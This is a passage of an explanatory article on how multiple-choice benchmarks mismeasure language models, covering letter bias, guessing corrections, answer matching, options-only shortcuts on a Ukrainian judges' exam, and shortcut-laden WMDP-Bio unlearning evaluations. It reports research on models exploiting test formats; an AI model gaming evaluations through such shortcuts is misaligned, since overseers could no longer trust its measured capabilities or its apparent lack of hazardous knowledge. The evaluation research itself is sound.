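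Scoring the written answer avoids this problem but requires a program that can recognise the answer. Lelièvre and colleagues found that an early version of their program underrated small models, which often ignored the required format. They changed the program to accept replies such as "Answer: A" and excluded any model that gave no clear choice in more than 5% of its replies.

There is less evidence on whether the mismatch persists in newer models. Ok and colleagues scored many of the open-weight models they tested by both first-token probabilities and written answers. With either method, more accurate models tended to have less positional skew, but this pattern across models doesn't show how often the two methods give the same answer to a question. For the closed models, they asked for a one-letter reply and scored what the model wrote.

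### Which errors average out

Averaging a model's accuracy over orders that put the right answer in each position equally often removes any advantage from where the right answers happen to be, but bias toward a letter or position can still lower the score. A model that computes every right answer internally but always outputs A would still average 25% on four-option questions.

Combining each option's scores across several orders can recover some of this lost accuracy. If a bias always adds the same amount to the logit of A, every option receives that amount once over a full rotation, so averaging each option's log-probabilities cancels the bias. Averaging is less effective when the model is unsure between two options. It makes the answer more stable, but the answer may still be wrong.

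Averaging scores over different option orders does not remove errors that occur in every order. A model that has learned that the atmosphere is mostly carbon dioxide will be wrong wherever that option appears, and a model that can't match options to their letters will stay near chance. Reordering also won't correct first-token scores that differ from what the model would write, or remove the advantage a model gains when it can identify the correct option without the question.

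## Do models score higher when the options are shown than when they answer freely?

Most current models score higher when the options are shown. In two comparisons from 2026, removing the options lowered average accuracy by about 16 and 31 points. Averaging over different option orders doesn't correct for this advantage, because the right answer is in the prompt whatever the order. Some small or early models score lower with the options shown, and look weaker than they are when they have to answer with letters.

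### How options help and how they hurt

Showing the options lets a model guess, and partial knowledge improves its odds. If the model can rule out oxygen and carbon dioxide as the main gas in the atmosphere, it only has to choose between nitrogen and argon. A model may also recognise an answer that it could not have produced, such as the name of a rare disease.

In mathematics, a model can work backwards from the options. If a question asks which number satisfies *x*³ − 4*x* = 15 and offers 2, 3, 4 and 5, the model can try each one until 3 works, without solving the equation algebraically. Options also show how specific the answer should be. "An antibiotic" may be a reasonable free answer, but a list of four antibiotics shows that the question asks for a particular drug.

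Options can also lower a score. A model may fail to match its answer to the right letter, or choose a plausible wrong option that it would not have produced when answering freely. The difference between the scores with and without options is the net result of all these effects.

### The correction for guessing

The standard correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks blindly among *k* options. If it knows a share *K* of the answers, its expected score *S* is:

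*S* = *K* + (1 − *K*) / *k*

Solving for *K* gives:

*K* = (*S* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

For example, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the other 40 will get about 10 of those right, for a score of 70%. The formula recovers the original 60%: (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60.

The correction is wrong when guesses are not blind. Suppose the model knows 60 answers and guesses on the other 40 questions. If it can rule out two wrong options on each of those 40, it scores about 80%, and the formula gives 73%. If it picks a tempting wrong option on all 40, it scores 60%, and the formula gives 47%.

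Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, apply the same idea in the other direction. They start with the model's accuracy in free answers, *F*, add what blind guessing would contribute, and subtract the result from its accuracy with options:

*E* = *S* − [*F* + (1 − *F*) / *k*]

They call *E* exploitation. A positive value means showing the options raised the score by more than blind guessing would. It does not show whether the model eliminated options, recognised the answer or worked backwards. *E* will also be too high if the grader marks correct free answers as wrong.

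### Two comparisons from 2026

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested twelve models on 2,576 four-option questions from three medical exam datasets, first with the options and then without them. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop, from 89.8% to 65.9%. MedGemma 4B, a small Google model specialised in medicine, had the largest, from 78.8% to 38.8%.

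Some models also changed places. MedGemma 27B led GPT-OSS 20B by 8.7 points with options but trailed it by 1.4 points without them.

The twelve models form six pairs, each with a larger and a smaller model from the same developer. On average, the larger models scored 10.1 points higher with options and 13.4 points higher without. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice makes smaller models look closer to larger ones than they are. Blind guessing alone could produce this effect. With four options, a model that guesses will on average get a quarter of the questions it would otherwise miss, which reduces the gap between any two models by a quarter. Reducing 13.4 points by a quarter gives 10.05, almost exactly the gap with options.

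*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on the same questions with and without five answer options. The questions covered one day's BBC News reports in six languages. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with the options and 70.2% to 71.1% without them, depending on which of three models graded the free answers. The gap ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, although Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100 of the 150 questions. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats.

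The last two columns below apply the formula for *E* to the average scores.

| Models | With options | Free answers | Free answers plus blind guessing | *E* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, all twelve | 82.3% | 50.9% | 63.2% | 19 |
| Medical, six larger | 87.3% | 57.6% | 68.2% | 19 |
| Medical, six smaller | 77.2% | 44.2% | 58.2% | 19 |
| News, six chatbots | 86.9% | 70.2–71.1% | 76.2–76.9% | 10–11 |

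Blind guessing would explain about 12 points of the 31-point gain from showing the options in the medical study, and 6 of the 16 points in the news study. The larger and smaller medical models gained the same amount beyond guessing, so these averages are not evidence that smaller models depend more on elimination or recognition.

The medical models must have done much better than guessing on the questions they could not answer freely. If showing the options never made them miss a question they could answer freely, they chose correctly on about 64% of the rest. Ruling out two wrong options every time and guessing between the other two would give only 50%.

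### Did strict grading widen the gap?

A grader that rejects correct free answers makes the options look more helpful than they are. In the medical study, Claude Sonnet 5 graded each free answer by comparing it with the text of the right option. A veterinarian reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections. But even if up to about one in ten rejections were wrong, a sample of 25 could easily include none of the errors. An error rate of one in ten would account for roughly 5 points of the 31-point gap.

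In the news study, all three graders agreed on 94.7% of the answers. This shows they applied similar standards, although they could all have been too strict in the same way.

More seriously, some questions make little sense without their options. One in the medical study reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and many true statements could complete it. Nananukul and Kejriwal do not report removing such questions. Such questions may be one reason accuracy fell by 36 points on MedMCQA, the set that contains this example, compared with 28 to 29 points on the other two.

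The models also wrote much less without options. By the study's token counts, they averaged about 2,200 tokens per question with options and 700 without. The comparison is rough because the counts include the prompts, and the figure with options covers 500 extra questions about research abstracts. But token use fell by far the most in the three models whose accuracy also fell most, MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and Qwen 3.5 9B. Without options, they used between a ninth and an eleventh as many tokens.

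Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options, since the two MedGemma models' scores fell the most. But shorter reasoning could also explain those drops, and the score of Qwen 3.5 9B, which isn't a medical model, fell almost as much.

### Grading free answers by matching

Both studies graded free answers by answer matching, as described in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The model under test sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model receives the question, that answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers match.

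Chandak and colleagues instruct the second model to accept an answer that is more detailed than the reference, as long as it includes everything in the reference and any numbers agree to within 1%. Because it has the reference, the second model does not need to know how to solve the problem. This makes its task easier than judging an answer without a reference, which requires that knowledge.

To compare grading methods, Chandak and colleagues used difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. A rule-based program can check whether two mathematical answers are equivalent, so they treated its verdicts on the free answers of Qwen2.5 7B as the truth. They measured how well each method agreed with these verdicts using Scott's π:

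π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right when it answers freely and 80 right when it sees the options, and the two verdicts agree on 64 questions. Chance agreement is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, where 0.65 is the average of the two accuracies. So π is (0.64 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.21. This is much lower than the raw agreement of 64% because most of that agreement would occur by chance.

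| Method | Scott's π on MATH |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 judging without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Text scoring | 0.07 |

In 85% of its errors, multiple-choice scoring gave the model credit for a question it could not answer freely. When the model had to judge each option separately, accepting the right one and rejecting all the others, its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% its free answers scored under answer matching. Much of the advantage of multiple choice therefore seems to come from comparing the options with one another.

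Chandak and colleagues used the correctness of a model's free answer as the ground truth, so π measures how well each method assesses the ability to answer freely. Multiple choice has a low π, but it may still be a good test of choosing among options.

Two of the researchers also graded free answers by hand, using questions from GPQA Diamond and from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. They kept only questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single right answer, which left 126 from GPQA Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro. When recent models did the answer matching, their grades agreed with a human grader's almost as well as the two humans' grades agreed with each other, even when the model was as small as Qwen3 4B. Multiple-choice results agreed with the human grades much less.

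### Changes in ranking and cost

Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models on these questions by both methods. When the models had to answer freely, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in rank on MMLU-Pro, as did Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among the models that rose in rank. Scores on GPQA Diamond dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model reached only about 60%, so a test that looks nearly solved in multiple choice can still be difficult without options.

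Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, and could cost less with Llama 4 Scout as the matcher. All the models wrote shorter responses without options, which offset the cost of running the matcher. With options, a model typically solved the problem first, then tried again or checked the options one by one if its answer was not listed. The medical models may have written less for the same reason, so a shorter response does not always mean that the model did less work to find an answer.

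Answer matching has limits. Removing unsuitable questions cut the datasets by more than half and left fewer questions on subjects such as law and history. A question with several right answers needs a reference answer for each. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or listing several.

### Reasoning with the options in view

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it has many chances to use the options. Raman and colleagues tested how much this matters, using 27 models, some of them reasoning models, and 15 benchmarks. In one format, the models saw the options before they reasoned. In another, they reasoned and answered without options. In a third, they reasoned without options, then saw the options and chose a letter.

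Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered freely, and the difference was even larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 must be an exception, because it scored 77.3% when answering freely and could gain at most 22.7 points.

Grading probably widened these gaps. Raman and colleagues used a program that accepted a number only if it equalled the correct answer rounded to the same number of significant figures. If the correct answer is 2.88 and a model writes 2.89, the program marks it wrong, but a model shown the options could still pick 2.88. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88, did not find it among the ten options and chose the closest, 3.2. This was still wrong because the answer key listed 0, but choosing the closest option can hide a small error when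 that option is correct.

When the options are shown, a model can pick the one closest to its free answer, but this explains only part of the difference in scores. Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models did this on only about 23% of the questions they got right with options and wrong without them.

The third format gives a fairer comparison because it ends with a letter, which is easy to grade. To be generous to this format, Raman and colleagues counted a question as correct if either the free answer or the later letter was right. They also subtracted what each model scored from the options alone, and subtracted chance from the score to which they compared it:

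(options in view − options only) − (reasoning first − 1/*k*)

They applied this to models without built-in reasoning, and to Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off for the last step. The result was positive for all but one model, so seeing the options during reasoning helps even when strict grading is not a factor. Multiple-choice accuracy remained a good guide to free-form accuracy when models reasoned only before seeing the options.

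Raman and colleagues also replaced one option with "No other option is correct". In four-option questions, this replaced the right answer a quarter of the time and a wrong one otherwise. The change lowered the scores of most reasoning models by 2 to 15 points, even though they had already reasoned about the question without options. When the right answer was missing, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose the new option only 58% of the time and a wrong option the rest of the time.

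"Exploitation" is a harsh word for some of what these models do. Checking each numerical option by putting it into an equation takes mathematical skill, although not the skill of solving the equation. Choosing an option because it looks different from the others takes no mathematical skill.

### Models that the labelled format underrates

Weak models can lose points because they have to answer with a letter, as the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla did. Evaluators introduced scoring the text of each option for GPT-3 because the model performed much better that way than when asked for a label.

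Gu and colleagues' 2024 results show how quickly this changed. Their standard uses whichever of the two formats gives a model the higher score. Four models with about 7 billion parameters (MPT, Falcon, RedPajama-INCITE and Llama 2) got their best ARC-Challenge scores, between 45.3% and 54.2%, with text scoring. Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, reached 78.6% with labels, while earlier reports that used text scoring had given it between 54.9% and 60.0%. The number of worked examples also differed between these tests, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of almost 20 points.

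By 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* used only labels for MMLU, because all the models it compared strongly preferred them.

A higher score when options are scored by their text does not show that a model can answer freely. The evaluator still compares only the listed options, so blind guessing earns points, and the method cannot handle an option such as "none of the above". On MATH, whether this method marked the model correct was almost unrelated to whether the model's free answer was correct.

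### When a score with options is too high or too low

Whether a multiple-choice score is too high depends on how the model will be used. If a doctor describes a case and asks for a diagnosis, the score is likely to overstate how often a current model will be right. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple choice.

In the two 2026 studies, models scored 11 to 40 points lower when they answered freely than when they were shown the options. The size of the drop depends on the model, the questions and the grading, so a developer can't find a model's free-answer score by subtracting a fixed number of points from its multiple-choice score, and has to test the model without options instead.

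A score with options is more relevant when the model will choose from a list in actual use. For example, a program that assigns each customer complaint to one of ten departments always has a list, so a test without options would make the model look worse at this job than it is. Multiple choice is a fair test for such jobs if its wrong options are as hard to reject as those the model will see in use.

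Scores in the labelled format are too low mainly for small base models and early checkpoints, which often cannot yet match options to letters.

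## Can a model pick the right option without seeing the question?

Many models can pick the right option without seeing the question at rates well above chance. Ovcharov (2026) reports in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* that GPT-5.6 chose the right option out of four 51.5% of the time on a Ukrainian exam for judges when the prompts left out the question. These questions had passed a filter meant to remove any that a model could answer this way.

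### Choosing a baseline

For the atmosphere question, an options-only prompt lists oxygen, nitrogen, argon and carbon dioxide with their letters and asks which one is right. Random guessing scores 25%, but a model can do better without even reading the options if some letters are correct more often than others. In the Ukrainian exam, always answering A scores 28.9%. Researchers therefore often use the score from always choosing the letter that is most often correct as a baseline.

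Balanced orderings, which put the right answer at each letter equally often, are a better control. With them, a score above 25% must come from the content of the options.

Simple text rules show whether the correct answers have an obvious surface pattern. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), which is about questions on videos, scores rules such as choosing the longest option, the shortest, or the one least like the others. A rule gets partial credit when options tie. For example, if two options tie for longest and one is right, the longest-option rule earns half a point.

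### Memory, comparison and guessing the question

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag, showing them only the answer options. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer position. The largest gain was 33 points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. These models are now old, but the paper also tested three explanations for the results that still matter.

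Models might pick the right option without the question because they had memorised the test. To check, Balepur and colleagues kept the question but made the options useless by printing the right answer beside all four letters, leaving the options blank or removing them. A model could then give the right letter only by remembering it. Accuracy beat the baseline only once, and only slightly. This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised the letters. They may still have memorised the wording of the right answers, which wouldn't help in these tests but could help when a prompt shows only the options.

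Another explanation is that models compare the options, for example by choosing the only even number. The researchers had the models judge each option alone as true or false, without the question, and scored the answers. A model that accepts *n* options including the right one gets 1/*n*, so if it accepts both oxygen and nitrogen and one of them is right, it gets 0.5. It gets 0 if it accepts only wrong options and 0.25 if it rejects all four.

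On ARC and MMLU, models did better when they saw all four options together, which suggests that comparison helps. On HellaSwag, Llama 2 did too, but Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time. Some of the apparent benefit of comparison may come from the crude scoring, however, because a model that accepts all four gases gets only 0.25 even if it rates nitrogen the most plausible.

The third explanation is that models infer the question from the options. Four gases as options, for example, might suggest a question about the atmosphere. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options, then answer its own question in a second prompt. This gave about the same accuracy as the plain options-only prompt on ARC and MMLU, and higher accuracy for three of the four models on HellaSwag. Replacing the invented question with a random one from the test lowered accuracy in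 11 of 12 cases, so the invented questions carried useful information.

The researchers then read some of the questions Llama 2 had invented for ARC. Among 50 cases in which it chose the right answer, 43 of its questions had an answer among the options, and 42% of those meant the same as the original question. In another sample of 100, which included failures, 28% matched the original. A person answering invented questions that had an answer among the options but did not match the original scored 29.3%, only a little better than guessing. Llama 2 could therefore sometimes reconstruct the question, but not often enough to explain all of its success.

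Reconstructing a question takes knowledge and reasoning, so a high options-only score does not always mean that a model relied on shallow cues. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about models that write out their reasoning. Their options-only scores are higher than those in earlier work, and their written reasoning shows that only some of their successes rely on shallow cues.

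Separating shortcuts from other ways of answering without the question affects how developers judge a benchmark. The toolkit *BenchMarker* (2026) checks for shortcuts by having three models answer without the question. Accuracy is slightly lower on the questions it flags, but much higher on the full set of questions that models can answer from the options alone. A developer who counted every options-only success as a shortcut would instead find that accuracy is higher on questions with shortcuts.

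### What a trained classifier can find

Balepur and colleagues also trained T5-Large, an older and smaller model, to choose the right answer from the options alone. On ARC it stayed close to the baseline, which suggests that the larger models relied on knowledge from their original training. On HellaSwag it reached 72.1%, well above Llama 2's score. People wrote the right endings in HellaSwag and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a classifier can learn to tell the two styles apart.

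Chandak and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on newer benchmarks with Qwen3 4B. They trained it on options without questions and tested it on unseen items. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half of the test items and tested on the other half. The last column below shows their results after the correction for guessing.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
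|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMMU-Pro consists of questions about images, and the classifier saw neither the image nor the question. MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU, yet more of its answers can be identified from the options alone. Its developers used GPT-4 Turbo to write the additional wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make such shortcuts more common.

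Some of the cues are easy to see. In the MMLU-Pro question for which Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88, nine of the ten options have the unit J/K, while the right one, 0, has no unit. In a biology question, the right option lists many more cell parts than any other.

Without this training, Qwen3 4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with the options alone. The other 18 points came from training on an answer key, which let the classifier learn which features tend to go with right answers. A model that takes the test normally has not had this training, so the 41% shows only that right and wrong options in MMLU-Pro differ in ways a classifier can learn. It does not show that any other model uses those differences, or that Qwen3 4B used them before training.

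A better classifier might exceed 41% by finding more patterns, and a larger model might do so by recognising right answers from knowledge that a 4-billion-parameter model lacks.

GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag with many flawed items removed, shows that testing a single prompted model can be misleading. Given only the answer options, prompted models did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better, so the patterns were still there.

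### A legal exam filtered against one model

Ovcharov tested whether filtering works better on a professional exam. He used 11,990 of the questions that Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges published in July 2024 for candidates to the appeal courts. Simple rules based on the options' text hardly help. Choosing the longest option scores 27.8%, and choosing the one with the most words scores 30.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% when given only the options.

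The right options might copy the wording of laws. To check, Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option. The search found exactly one of the four options in 19.6% of the questions, and that option was right 65.1% of the time. He reports this as an accuracy of 12.8%, below chance, because he counts every other question as wrong. With random guesses on the rest, the search would score about 33%, not far below Haiku. In a sample of about 200 questions, neither Haiku nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 did clearly better when the right answer quoted a law, which is better evidence against copying.

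The filter worked as follows:

1. Show Haiku the options without the question eight times, in a random order each time.
2. Remove the question if Haiku is right at least five times. Random guessing would do this on 2.7% of questions.
3. Keep the others, provided that Haiku gave a readable answer at least six times.

Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 questions. Guessing would be expected to achieve this on fewer than one question. Haiku was wrong all eight times on 3,517 questions. The filter kept 8,128 questions, on which Haiku scored 20.4%.

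Ovcharov then gave the options of these 8,128 questions to 18 other models. Each question appeared once, in its original order, so a preference for certain letters could raise or lower the score. He estimated this effect from how often each model chose each letter. For example, Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time, C 7% and D 1%. The right answer was A for 29.0% of the questions, C for 24.1% and D for 22.3%. Its habit alone would therefore earn:

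0.92 × 29.0% + 0.07 × 24.1% + 0.01 × 22.3% ≈ 28.6%

Without rounding the inputs, the figure is 28.7%. Llama scored 29.2%, so almost all of its apparent success came from answering A.

| Model | Options only | Expected from habit | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
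| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used for the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

The other 12 models gained less than DeepSeek V4 Pro. So the filtered exam seemed hard to answer without the questions when tested on Haiku and most other models, but the two strongest models could still answer about half of it that way.

The other models appear to learn something from the options despite their low scores. On a sample of 200 questions the filter had removed, 11 of the 12 models tested scored between 51.8% and 78.9%. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, scored 64.5% on those questions and 23.2% on the ones the filter kept, which together imply a score of about 36% on the full exam.

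The filter also favours questions on which Haiku prefers a wrong option, and models with similar preferences tend to make the same mistakes. Ten of the 12 models agreed with Haiku's choice 42% to 53% of the time, compared with about 25% if their choices were unrelated. Part of the fall in their scores may therefore come from shared errors.

Because the exam was public, the strongest models might have seen it in training. Ovcharov tested this by hiding one wrong option and asking three models to reproduce it, since nobody could derive its exact wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the original wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may have seen some of the questions. But they were no more likely to answer those questions correctly from the options alone than the other questions. The margins of error were wide, and he reports no such test for GPT-5.6, so recall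 remains possible.

### Moving the right answer through every position

A second test removes the effect of letter habits without estimating it. Ovcharov took 400 of the questions that the filter had kept and tested each one four times, with the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn. The wrong options stayed in the same order, and the prompt still left out the question text.

Suppose that a model ignores the content of the options and picks position *j* at a fixed rate *q*_*j*. With the right answer at A, its accuracy is *q*_A, and the same holds for the other positions. Because the model always picks one of the four:

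accuracy_A + accuracy_B + accuracy_C + accuracy_D = *q*_A + *q*_B + *q*_C + *q*_D = 1

The first of two hypothetical models only follows its habit. The second recognises the right option in 20% of the questions, whatever its position, and follows the same habit in the other 80%.

| Position of the right answer | Habit only | Recognises 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 28% |
| B | 20% | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 36% |
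| C | 30% | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44% |
| D | 40% | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 52% |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Average | 25% | 40% |

If a model recognises a share *r* of the right answers and follows its habit otherwise, the sum is 4*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + 3*r*. This gives a rough way to interpret the real results:

| Model | Sum of the four accuracies | Average | Implied share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
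| Nova Pro | 1.085 | 27.1% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.427 | 35.7% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.009 | 50.2% | 34% |

Nova Pro's average accuracy was within the margin of error of 25%, the rate expected from random guessing. Sonnet strongly favored the last position, so its accuracy ranged from 12.2% when the right answer was at A to 65.0% when it was at D. It still used the content of the options, because its average was above 25%, and a preference for D alone would have left the average at 25%. GPT-5.6 scored close to 50% at every position.

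A sum above one shows that a model uses the options' content, but a model that uses it can still have a sum of one. It could recognise the right option in some questions and choose a tempting wrong one in others, so that the two effects cancel out. This is a real possibility here, because the filter kept questions on which Haiku tended to prefer a wrong option.

Shuffling the options does not solve the problem, because it changes their positions but not their wording. One exam question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. Two of the options, in translation, are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Anyone who knows the civil code can recognise the first as legal language whichever letter it has, so averaging over several orders does not remove this clue. GPT-5.6 scored 52.4% on the 400 questions in their original order, close to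 its average of 50.2% over the four positions.

Changing the labels made little difference either. Options-only accuracy varied by less than three points across Latin letters, Cyrillic letters and numbers in each of the three models. Sonnet chose the first option 9% to 10% of the time under all three sets of labels, so its avoidance of that option seems to depend on position rather than the letter A. Zheng and colleagues found that labels were the main cause of bias in older models.

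### Repairs and a better format

Ovcharov also replaced the wrong options with right answers to other questions from the same area of law, so that every option was a true statement of the law. On 197 questions, Sonnet's options-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. He considers the new set just as exploitable, because someone could pick an option that the model rejected. But a random choice among the three options that Sonnet rejected would be right only about 28% of the time, so the new set is less exploitable than he suggests. It is still not neutral, since something about the right options made Sonnet avoid them.

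Wrong options written by Sonnet did no better. On 113 questions, Sonnet's options-only accuracy was 38.1% with its own wrong options and 27.4% with the original ones. The sample is too small to establish a difference, but a developer can avoid the risk by not testing a model on options it wrote.

LEXam, a benchmark from Swiss university law exams, needed no repair. It has 1,655 four-option questions whose options, such as "i and iii", refer to numbered statements in the question. Sonnet and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8% without the question, compared with 64.2% and 80.8% with it. The options mean nothing without the statements, so a model has little to recognise. Many subjects could use this format, although combining several statements also makes a question harder in other ways.

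For tests with self-contained options, Ovcharov recommends filtering questions with several models from different developers and publishing each model's options-only score, corrected for its tendency to pick certain letters. His evidence comes from one exam and one filtering model, so he does not claim that every filter will fail against every stronger model.

### Shortcuts in a test of hazardous knowledge

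A model's ability to answer from the options alone is a particular problem when researchers want to show that it lacks certain knowledge. WMDP-Bio is a public set of 1,273 four-option questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest option answers 46% of them correctly. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports 42%, perhaps because it measures length or handles ties differently. A model with no knowledge of the subject could therefore score far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

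In the same 2024 paper, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters answered 172 WMDP-Bio questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For 39 of these, it also chose the right option in all 24 orders when the prompt left out the question. Consistency across orders is good protection against letter bias, but it did not show that the model needed the question.

O'Brien and colleagues were training models from scratch on data with documents on hazardous biology removed, so they needed a reliable measure. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B the WMDP-Bio options without the questions, and the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three chose the right option on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected if each had guessed randomly and independently. The researchers removed those 405 questions and call the remaining 868 the robust set.

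One study compared a model trained on all the data with two trained on filtered data, one using a strong filter and the other a weak filter that removed fewer documents.

| Training data | All questions | 405 removed questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

On the full set of questions, both filtered models scored lower than they would have by always picking the longest option, so their scores of about 40% are weak evidence that they know any of the material.

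However, filtering the training data lowered scores most on the 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The strong filter lowered scores by 24 points on those questions and by 8.5 on the robust set. If success on the 405 questions depended only on cues such as length, removing biology documents should have made little difference. Some of it probably depends on knowing which statements about biology are plausible, so removing these questions discards some evidence of knowledge as well as the shortcuts. Removing them also reduces the strong filter's measured effect from 12.9 points to 8.5, although in each case the drop is just under half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance.

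The robust set also contains shortcuts. A question stayed in if at least one of the three models got it wrong from the options alone, so the other two could still have answered it that way. The reported scores imply that the three models averaged about 30% on the 868 questions when they saw only the options. A stronger model might do much better, as GPT-5.6 did on the legal exam.

For a stricter test, O'Brien and colleagues made a second version that uses text scoring, so the model never sees the options together. They excluded 197 questions that make no sense without the list, such as those with "all of the above", and kept 1,076. The models trained on filtered data scored at about chance on this version. Text scoring can miss knowledge a model has, but the result suggests that some of these models' remaining success on the robust set came from the multiple-choice format.

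The two versions also gave different results when the researchers tried to bring out hidden knowledge. They optimised changes to the models' hidden states so that the models answered 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes on other questions. This worked surprisingly well on the robust multiple-choice set but not with text scoring. The researchers suspect that the changes brought out general tricks for multiple choice rather than knowledge of biology. If so, a higher multiple-choice score after such changes does not by itself show that a model had hidden knowledge.

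## When the question is shown, does the answer depend on it?

GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the filtered Ukrainian exam when shown only the options. This score doesn't show how it answers the full exam, because a model that can often answer without the question may still use the question when the prompt includes it. Similarly, a student who could guess many answers from the options would usually still read the questions.

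The same problem arose in natural language inference, where a model judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. Classifiers given only one of the two texts did surprisingly well, which suggested that models given both might also ignore the other text. Srikanth and Rudinger tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They took examples that a one-text classifier got right and edited the other text so that a different label became correct. Models given both texts could still use the edited text, even when the unedited one strongly suggested the old label.

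### One question, three changes

Question dependence is the change in an option's log-odds when someone removes, replaces or edits the question and leaves the options alone. If *p* is the option's probability among the listed options:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

dependence = log-odds with the original question − log-odds after the change

Here are invented numbers for nitrogen in the atmosphere question:

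| Question in the prompt | Probability of nitrogen | Log-odds | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: which gas makes up most of the atmosphere? | 80% | 1.39 | – |
| Removed | 50% | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| Replaced: which planet is closest to the Sun? | 40% | −0.41 | 1.79 |
| Edited: which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? | 5% | −2.94 | 4.33 |

If no other gas gets more than 40% in the third row, the model picks nitrogen in all of the first three rows. Its accuracy would then be the same with or without the question, even though the question changes nitrogen's percentage.

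Removing the question can also give a value near zero for a model that relies on the question. If the model guesses from the four gases that the missing question is about the atmosphere, its probability for nitrogen may stay at 80%. The model would still switch its answer to carbon dioxide when shown the edited question.

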